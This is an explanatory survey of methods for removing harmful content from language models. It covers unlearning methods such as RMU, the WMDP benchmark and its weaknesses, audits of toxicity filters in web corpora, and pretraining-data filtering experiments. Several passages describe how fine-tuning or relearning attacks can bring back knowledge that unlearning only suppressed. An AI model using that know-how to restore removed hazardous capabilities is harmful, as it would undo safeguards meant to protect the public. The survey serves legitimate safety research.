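# Removing harmful content from pre-trained language models by cutting parameters and retraining on curated data

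## What it means to remove harmful content from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. A chatbot produces its answers by picking one piece after another. Developers train these models on enormous collections of web pages, which contain insults, threats, explicit material, and some information that could help somebody cause serious harm. Filters catch only part of this before training, so some of it ends up in the model. Researchers have tried filtering the text better, cutting out the parts of a trained model that hold the harmful content, training the model further on trusted text, and combinations of these.

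### How a model learns from web text

Training begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a run of tokens and predicts the one that follows. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, gives this process its usual name, pre-training. A single number, the loss, measures how badly the predictions went:

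$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), $T$ for the length of the text, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of text. Each update is called a step. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each.

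This loss is computed the same way for a chemistry lecture and a racist rant. Anything that helps the model predict the next token in either one lowers the loss, so the training updates encode it in the parameters.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. A layer's two main parts are its attention heads and its feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies over a mix of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which compares the incoming vector with a pattern stored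 in its weights. The better the match, the more of its own output vector the neuron adds. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router network selects a few of them for each token.

So there are several things one could cut: single weights, neurons, heads, whole experts. None of them comes with a label.

### Offensive text and hazardous knowledge

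"Harmful content" covers two rather different things, and a method that works on one may fail on the other.

The category of offensive text covers insults, hate speech, threats and explicit material, along with the model's tendency to produce them. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found sentence openings that led every model they tested to produce highly toxic text. Many of the openings were toxic themselves, but some contained nothing worse than an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". In those cases, the problem is that the model gives toxic continuations too high a probability. The model may still need every word in the resulting insult elsewhere, if only to recognise an insult when a moderator asks about one.

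Hazardous knowledge means facts and methods that could help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) grade biological knowledge by hazard. It ranges from harmless facts, such as that mitochondria power the cell, to clearly dangerous information, such as a recipe for smallpox. In between is expert virology such as reverse genetics, the laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses, which has legitimate uses but also brings someone closer to making a weapon. The concern is that the model stores such knowledge at all, even if it rarely volunteers it, because someone who intends harm will look for it and may work hard to extract it.

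That difference affects what counts as success. Offensive text does harm when it appears without the user asking for it, so making it much less frequent is worthwhile. Hazardous knowledge can do harm if a determined user extracts it even once, so reducing how often it appears is not enough.

### The proposal

The proposed method has three steps. First, an experimenter finds the parameters that encode the harmful content and cuts them, usually by setting them to zero. These parameters nearly always have other functions too, so cutting them damages the model. The experimenter then repairs it by training it further on ordinary text prediction, using curated data, which is text selected or written to be free of the harmful content. Finally, the experimenter tests the repaired model, and the test must include an attempt to bring the content back.

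*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting information from a model is not like deleting it from a database, because nobody can cleanly identify and delete a contained piece of information in the parameters. If this is true without exception, cutting parameters cannot work as advertised. But the proposal requires only that the harmful content sits in a small enough set of parameters that cutting them damages it more than everything else, or that a model can be trained so that it does. Experiments would have to establish whether either condition holds, and the answer might well differ between a tendency and a store of facts.

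In the repair step, text close to the removed subject would best restore the useful knowledge around it, but is also the most likely to teach the removed content again. Li and colleagues had this problem with their own method, which uses benign text but doesn't cut parameters. They had collected harmless biology and computing documents, but found that the method worked better when the benign text was clearly different in content, so they used general Wikipedia articles instead.

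Experiments of this kind use a *forget set*, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what it should keep. In Li and colleagues' biology experiments, the forget set was a corpus of research papers and the retain set was those Wikipedia articles. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, an early paper on the subject, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used pairs of harmful prompts and harmful replies as the forget set for harmful answers. They point out that the pairs need not come from the model's training data because they stand for a general concept, so the method has to work on similar examples outside the set.

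*Suppression* stops a model from outputting harmful content, while *removal* eliminates from its parameters whatever would let that content return quickly. Suppression can happen at almost any stage between prompt and answer, and the survey *SoK* (2025) sorts such methods by whether they act on the input, the internal activations or the output scores. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), uses a scale instead of two categories. It adds a middle level for knowledge that a method has weakened inside the model without eliminating it, and classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression. The scale is probably more accurate, but the two-way distinction is still useful because either suppression or removal can produce output that looks clean, and relearning experiments have repeatedly brought back content that had seemed gone.

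"Quickly" needs a standard of comparison, since any model will learn anything if trained for long enough. One such standard is the *oracle model*, which *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model trained on the original model's pre-training data with everything directly related to the unwanted capability perfectly filtered out. In one of the paper's experiments, the original model learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for the harmful content, and the oracle learned from the English alone. This is easy to arrange with two languages and a model of 100 million parameters. But nobody has perfect labels for virology in a web-scale corpus, and each oracle requires a full training run, so most experiments on realistic content use an approximation or no oracle at all.

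### How this differs from deleting one person's data

Much of the vocabulary comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this interpretation is still disputed. Retraining the whole model for each request would be prohibitively expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper methods, which they called "machine unlearning".

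In that setting the goal has an exact definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part of it that must go. The shortcut succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\mathrm{Train}(D),\,F)\;\approx\;\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

where $\approx$ means that the two procedures, each of them partly random, yield models that one cannot tell apart within a stated tolerance. What the resulting model can do is beside the point. If the retrained model can still answer a question, the unlearned one should answer it too.

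Harmful content fits this definition badly. There is no list $F$, only a policy about what the model should not do, and someone has to decide what that policy covers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model should lose only step-by-step instructions for making a bomb or broadly relevant chemistry as well. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deletion of a specified dataset and use other names for everything else. Their argument is reasonable, but researchers working on hazardous knowledge mostly use "unlearning" for both suppression and removal.

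The oracle marks the best that removing data can achieve, but it is not necessarily safe. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalise. Similarly, a model that never saw a paper on some dangerous synthesis might piece part of it together from ordinary chemistry.

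### RMU, the usual comparison

The crudest way to make a model forget is gradient ascent, which reverses training by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. Yao and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches, the loss on harmful examples had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000, it answered harmful prompts with blank space or gibberish, and often answered ordinary questions with nonsense too. Later methods therefore add an explicit loss term to protect the model's other abilities.

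Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the best known of them, and many later experiments use it as the method to beat. Li and colleagues introduced it together with their benchmark. It fine-tunes the model on a two-part objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

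Here $h(x)$ is the model's activation at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ is the activation at the same layer in an untouched copy. The vector $u$ points in a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push activations in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the right-hand term. The left-hand term pushes the activations for all forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, and the right-hand term keeps the activations for retain-set text where they were. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain why this garbles the answers in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. If the push succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same random vector whatever the hazardous question was, and the scores they compute for the next token become close to random.

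RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Li and colleagues' biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's general knowledge barely changed. Simple classifiers trained on its activations could not recover the answers either. However, RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues say that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also left later fine-tuning out of their threat model, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can always apply RMU last. But anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it.

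### Measuring what is left

For offensive text, the standard test is Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from English web text. The model under test writes 25 short continuations for each opening, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier, gives each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Expected maximum toxicity* measures how toxic the worst continuations are by averaging the highest of the 25 scores over all openings. *Toxicity probability* is the share of openings for which at least one score reaches 0.5.

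| Model | Expected maximum, harmless openings | Expected maximum, toxic openings | Toxicity probability, harmless openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

In Gehman and colleagues' figures, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, not the share of its output that is toxic. A model that produced a toxic continuation 2.6% of the time, independently on every try, would also score 0.48. Both measures depend on the number of tries, so scores are comparable only when that number is the same. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum is 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

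The classifier also makes mistakes. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2, the kind of text the test scores. Toxicity classifiers rely heavily on swearwords, and they overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is in African American English. A model could therefore improve its score by not mentioning minorities.

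The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark from Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and found that Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. In their interpretation, a model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to put the facts together. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four current open models with biology scores between 78% and 86%.

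WMDP has a serious weakness, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Their own unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so on the original questions an apparent success at removing knowledge could have been little more than a change in test-taking habits. They made two stricter versions. One leaves out the questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together, but measures how probable the model finds each answer separately. Strong models need not depend much on shortcuts. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports one that scores 85.2% on the original biology questions and 80.1% on a paraphrased "robust" version.

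The 46% figure also affects how to interpret RMU's result. An otherwise intact model that had never read any virology could still pick the longest answer and score well above 25%. RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 31.2%, which suggests that it scrambled the model more than it made it ignorant of virology. This fits Dang and colleagues' account of near-random output scores. It also illustrates Yoon and colleagues' warning that a lower score on a forgetting test is not always better, because a model that never saw the data may still get some answers right.

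To check that the model keeps its other abilities, nearly everyone reports its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 topics from law to college biology. The average can hide large drops in individual topics. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall accuracy from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy on the virology and computer security topics fell steeply. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report two figures, one for high-school and college biology and one for the 53 topics with no biology.

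None of these scores distinguishes suppression from removal. To test for removal, an experimenter trains the edited model further, on the forget set or on harmless text, and counts the steps or tokens until the content comes back. A step count is hard to interpret alone because the number of tokens per step varies. O'Brien and colleagues used batches of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens per step, and their longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A hundred steps with a batch of four short passages would be a far weaker test. The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so Lee and colleagues repeat the attack at several rates and report the one that recovers the most. They then run the same attack on the oracle. If the edited model relearns the content much faster than the oracle does, its parameters still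 held information that the oracle's never contained.

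## Audits of what filters leave in web corpora

Researchers audit a corpus by running a detector for harmful content on a sample of its documents and reporting the share that it flags. The detector may be a list of words, a small classifier, or a large language model with written instructions. All of them make mistakes. *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful documents that the detector flags. A filter is also a detector, but developers delete whatever it flags. An audit of a filtered corpus therefore uses one imperfect detector to check another, and the result depends on both.

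The main audits deal almost entirely with offensive text. The closest any of them comes to covering hazardous knowledge is a category for illegal activities, which includes hacking.

### The early audits

Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web every month. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in a snapshot from late 2020 and selected pages by language, which left 5.8 million pages. They looked for hate speech with DELIMIT, a neural classifier trained on social media posts; HateSonar, an older statistical classifier; and a list of hateful words and phrases.

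The three methods gave similar rates, between 4% and 6.4%, but this agreement offers limited reassurance because they flagged different kinds of content. The word list mostly picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups. The word-list rate also depends on how many matches a page needs to be counted. Luccioni and Viviano required at least three, which gave 6.38%. Requiring only one would have given 17.78%.

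These rates are for pages before any quality filtering. To see what a filter would leave, Luccioni and Viviano scored every page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. The score, *perplexity*, is the exponential of the model's average loss and is low for text that resembles Wikipedia. They then compared the whole sample with the third that had the lowest perplexity.

| Detector | Whole sample | Third most like Wikipedia |
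|---|---|---|
| Three or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% |
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% |
| Three or more hateful terms | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% |

The perplexity filter removed most of the pornography but hardly any of the hate speech. The share of hate speech, as measured by DELIMIT, rose. This is probably because perplexity measures whether a page reads like encyclopedia prose, and a racist essay in full sentences may read that way, unlike a page stuffed with pornographic search terms.

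A year earlier, Gehman and colleagues had audited two corpora built from links that Reddit users had posted. OpenAI used WebText to train GPT-2, and OpenWebText is a public imitation of it. Each has about 8 million documents. Perspective API gave a toxicity score of at least 0.5 to 4.3% of WebText and 2.1% of OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums and the group behind OpenWebText had not. The blocklist may not explain the difference, since the two groups collected links over different periods and only about 29% of the documents overlap. But it clearly missed a lot. Gehman and colleagues matched the overlapping documents against Reddit records and found that GPT-2 had been trained on at least 63,000 documents that users had also shared on forums that Reddit later banned or was restricting.

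Both audits are now dated. The corpora were small by present standards, the detectors came from social media or news comments, and nobody had yet examined what the filters removed.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge, Sap and colleagues, audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which was extracted from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One of C4's filters discards every document that contains any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

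Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions. The blocklist had cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million (under 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). Deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. This is probably because a single listed word is enough to delete a document, and longer documents are more likely to contain one.

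Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The clusters reflect topic, not offensiveness, so some of the remaining 69% may have deserved deletion. The researchers also read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of those with "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and of those with "gay", 36%. Most of the sample was therefore text the filter was meant to remove, but several of the wrongly deleted documents were about same-sex marriage or dating.

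The clearest harm was to dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of English dialects to assign each document to the variety it most resembled, and computed how much of each variety the blocklist had removed:

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

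The dialect model learned from tweets, so it may count a page as African American English partly because the page is informal, and informal pages contain more swearing whoever writes them. But this is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 42% and 6.2%. The scarcity of African American English in C4 must come mostly from the crawl and the other filters, since the variety accounts for 0.07% of documents and would have accounted for only about 0.11% without the blocklist.

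Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text. They argue that a model trained on the remaining text will work badly on text by and about the people whose writing the list removes. Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering with Perspective API could have the same effect, because the API is biased against African American English.

### Separating the topic from the intent

Audits from 2025 onwards use better detectors, newer corpora and more careful definitions of "harmful". In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) divide web pages into three classes. *Toxic* pages promote harm or help people do it. *Topical* pages, such as a news report on a riot or a clinical page about eating disorders, discuss the same subjects without that intent. The rest are *safe*. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it classify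 a million English pages from each of three corpora: raw Common Crawl, C4, and FineWeb, a more recent corpus made from Common Crawl.

| Corpus | Toxic, all kinds | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: self-harm | Toxic: illegal activities | Topical, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

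FineWeb's total of harmful content is only slightly below the raw crawl's. Its filters cut sexual content by more than half but did not reduce the other two kinds. Topical pages are three times as common in FineWeb as in the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to quality filters that remove shopping sites and so leave a larger share of news, health and law. A word list cannot separate topical pages from toxic ones because both use the same words.

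An unknown part of the 3.9% consists of false alarms. On 491 pages that two experts labelled by hand, the GPT-4o instructions reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective API. But roughly a third of the test pages were toxic, against a few per cent of the web. These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% or 6% of the harmless test pages, which is more than the toxic share it reported for any of the three corpora. The error rate on ordinary pages must be a good deal lower, because the researchers chose many of the test pages for being borderline. The self-harm figures are especially doubtful, since precision there was only 0.59 even on the test set.

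Running GPT-4o over billions of pages would be very expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train a small classifier, HarmFormer, with 149 million parameters. It reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and assigns one of the three classes for each of five kinds of harm. Its overall precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81 look excellent, but they measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels and not with the experts'. They also hide large differences between the kinds of harm:

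| Kind of toxic content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological (misinformation, radicalisation) | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |

HarmFormer misses more than half of the hateful pages that GPT-4o flagged, and GPT-4o itself found only 61% of the pages that experts labelled hateful. Many of the errors involve pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

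The distinction between topical and toxic works well for offensive text, where intent matters most, but poorly for hazardous knowledge. Mendu and colleagues class tutorials on ethical hacking as topical, so a filter should keep them, but the methods in these tutorials work just as well for a reader with bad intentions.

### Filters disagree with each other and with people

Different filters delete substantially different text, which suggests that "harmful" has no settled meaning. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters from published training pipelines on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, looking at passages that mention a named person. Of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, a second flagged only 35.8%. Perspective API, at a strict threshold, flagged 459 sentences, while each of the other two classifiers flagged over 2,000.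 Of the two word lists, the C4 blocklist mostly caught pornography, while a list of slurs caught terms such as "slave" and "blacks".

Stranisci and Hardmeier also confirmed, on newer data, the old finding about quality filters. They trained one classifier to prefer pages that resemble Wikipedia and another to prefer pages that resemble OpenWebText. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those the harm filters had flagged (90.5% in their table, 93.5% in their text). The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both classifiers raised the toxic share of the text, so a developer who relies on quality filtering to clean a corpus may make it slightly more toxic.

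All five word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a rate at least as high as mentions of men with similar origins. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, so part of the difference probably comes from text that the developers wanted to delete.

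In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guardrails over sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. Guardrails are models that developers normally use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

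The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are the hard ones, so the precision of about 11% should not be taken as the filters' precision in general. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate, because much of that overlap would occur by chance when both mostly answer "keep". Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender ones. These rates are evidence of a bias, but they are little help in estimating how often a filter would delete an ordinary mention.

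In the same audit, one guardrail flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning, about 1.1% of the roughly 257,000 that all four filters had passed. The true number of harmful sentences is probably much smaller, since the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged.

### Why the errors are hard to avoid

Word-list filters don't use context, and classifiers often use too little. Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters, including the toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training corpus. That classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors scrape the skin to examine a wart, presumably because the sentence mentions scraping and blood clots. None of the four filters flagged a sentence that offered cannabis sweets for sale in polite language.

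Even with context, the same words can be abuse, a quotation or an objection. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index over the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus that a Swiss project had already filtered for its own language model. They searched the German part for "halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your trap". The top results included a translation page, an entry in a humorous encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. In a related English corpus, a search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages making the claim, reports of courts rejecting it, and a page where the claim appears as a question with the answer "No". The index covers the whole corpus, whereas the earlier audits took samples. However, it finds only phrases that somebody thinks to search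 for, so it gives examples but no overall rate of harmful content.

People also struggle to decide what to remove. The students in Stranisci and colleagues' study marked one advertisement for sexual services for removal because it treats women as commodities, but chose to keep another because deleting it would make sex workers less visible. Better classifiers will not settle what to remove when the people who write the labels disagree.

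Page length is a further problem because most toxicity classifiers were trained on comments or single sentences, while filters usually act on whole web pages. A forum thread can contain one page of abuse among fifty pages of gardening advice. Deleting the thread removes the advice too, while averaging the score over the whole thread hides the abuse and leaves it in the corpus. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, they split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score, which finds isolated toxic passages but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless pages.

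Tools are weaker and audits fewer outside English. Mendu and colleagues studied only English, and Dodge and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other languages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches the Slovak part of FineWeb-2 for defects. Several of the groups of bad documents it found consist of adult spam, although the corpus's makers had already marked documents that match a profanity list. By contrast, only 0.009% of sampled documents in the same corpus still contain a real email address, while 3.74% contain a placeholder where anonymisation software removed something. A simple rule can match email addresses because they have a fixed form, but spammers can reword their advertisements.

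For Chinese, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) uses token counts instead of classifying documents. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way of building a model's vocabulary, repeatedly merges the adjacent pieces of text that occur together most often into a new token, so a spam phrase that appears often enough becomes a token of its own. The audit builds a vocabulary from a sample of the corpus, looks up on the web what the suspicious tokens refer to, and adds up how often they occur. This works well for repetitive pollution but would miss a harmful text that appears only once.

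### What better filtering costs

Limited computing power is becoming a weaker explanation for crude filters. Researchers have often pointed out that a corpus can have billions of pages, and that checking a page against a word list takes almost no computation. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained small language models to label documents in 57 languages on 18 properties, including a five-level rating of content safety. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 10.3 hours to label a million documents on one current data-centre GPU (the type of chip used to run such models). A billion documents would therefore take about 10,300 hours on one GPU, which is over a year, or about ten hours on a thousand. In one run, Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 older GPUs.

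Most university groups lack the resources to run a classifier over an entire corpus, but companies that train large models have them. Running a word list over everything and a classifier only on the text the list flags takes less computing power. O'Brien and colleagues did this with an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used for training.

Idahl and colleagues' model is affordable, but they measured its accuracy by its agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model, rather than with human labels. Some of the commercial models they used to create training labels also refused to process the problematic documents, so the researchers had to label a small set by hand.

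### Precision, recall and a billion documents

O'Brien and colleagues' filter for dangerous biology has 98% recall and 44% precision. Suppose a filter with those rates is run on a hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, 1% of which are harmful. It would catch 9.8 million of the 10 million harmful documents and leave 200,000. Because only 44% of the documents it deletes would be harmful, it would delete about 22 million in total, including some 12 million harmless ones.

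The calculation takes for granted that the precision would be 44% on this particular corpus. In general it would not be, because precision depends on how common harmful documents are. Let $\pi$ be the harmful share of the documents (the base rate), $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless documents that the filter flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

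The recall and the false-alarm rate are properties of the filter, at least as long as the documents are of the same kind. When harmful documents become rarer, the left-hand term in the denominator shrinks and the false alarms take over. Researchers usually enrich their test sets with harmful examples, since a random sample would contain too few to measure anything. A precision of 44% on such a set can mean very different things for the corpus:

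| Harmful share of the test set | Implied false-alarm rate | Documents deleted from the corpus | Harmless ones among them | Precision on the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 22 million | 12 million | 44% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 75 million | 65 million | 13% |
| 20% | 31% | 318 million | 309 million | 3% |

The filter misses the same 200,000 harmful documents in every row, and in the bottom row it also removes almost a third of the corpus.

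False alarms can similarly distort the share of harmful content that an audit reports. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier that rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) over about 500 million documents from Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Documents rated 3 or higher contained 5.5% of the tokens. That figure alone does not show how much of the corpus is harmful, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless document in twenty would flag nearly as much of a corpus with nothing harmful in it.

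High recall is harder to establish than high precision. Researchers can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged documents, but to estimate recall they have to find the harmful documents the filter missed. If there are 200,000 of these among 978 million documents, a random sample of 5,000 will contain one on average. Researchers therefore measure recall on harmful examples they collected in some other way, and the filter may do worse on examples they did not think to collect.

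### From leftover documents to a model's behaviour

An audit counts documents without training a model, so it cannot show how much the 200,000 leftover documents would affect one. Dodge and colleagues came closest to linking a corpus's contents to a model's behaviour. A question-answering model pre-trained on C4 favoured "Jewish" over "Arab" when guessing which of two people a flattering description fitted. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% of those near "Arab". The two findings match, but Dodge and colleagues point out that they have not shown that the text caused the model's preference. Mendu and colleagues left training a model on their filtered data to future work.

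A few leftover insults among hundreds of millions of documents might make no noticeable difference to how often a model insults people, but one clear description of a rare and dangerous method might matter if the model can learn it from a single example. The leftovers might also be irrelevant, since data that pass a screen can still make a model behave badly. To find out whether the leftovers matter, researchers have to train models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus and compare them.

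## Models trained from scratch on filtered text

Experimenters train one model on filtered text and another on the full corpus, with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training settings, and give both models the same tests. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the filter. Comparing two released models cannot isolate the filter's effect, because they also differ in size, the rest of their data and their later training.

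Filtering also makes the corpus smaller, which complicates even this design. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some documents twice, so that every model saw the same number of tokens. Another solution is to delete the same amount of harmless text from a third corpus. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used this control with very small models. Deleting all toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, made the models less biased and slightly less capable. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced capability equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the loss of capability came from having less text.

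Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Repeating runs would show how large these differences are, but each run is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for about five days on 128 data-centre GPUs, and the computing contract for all their pre-training runs cost $476,000.

### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions, a phase developers call annealing. The filter has two stages. They built the first by using a large open model to list the technical terms in 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set, and kept the 6,178 terms that passed further checks. Any document that contains at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, a classifier trained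 on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The "strong" filter deletes every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It deleted 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter does the same in pre-training but uses the classifier during annealing, where it deleted 4.96% of the documents. Most of what the strong filter deleted was probably harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues used both stages and deleted only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be dangerous, they deleted only 0.94% of the pre-training documents. The blocklist's precision of 44% was measured on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were dangerous, so its precision on the real corpus must have been much lower.

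| Filter | Biology, options shown together | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong: blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak: classifier added in annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier added throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

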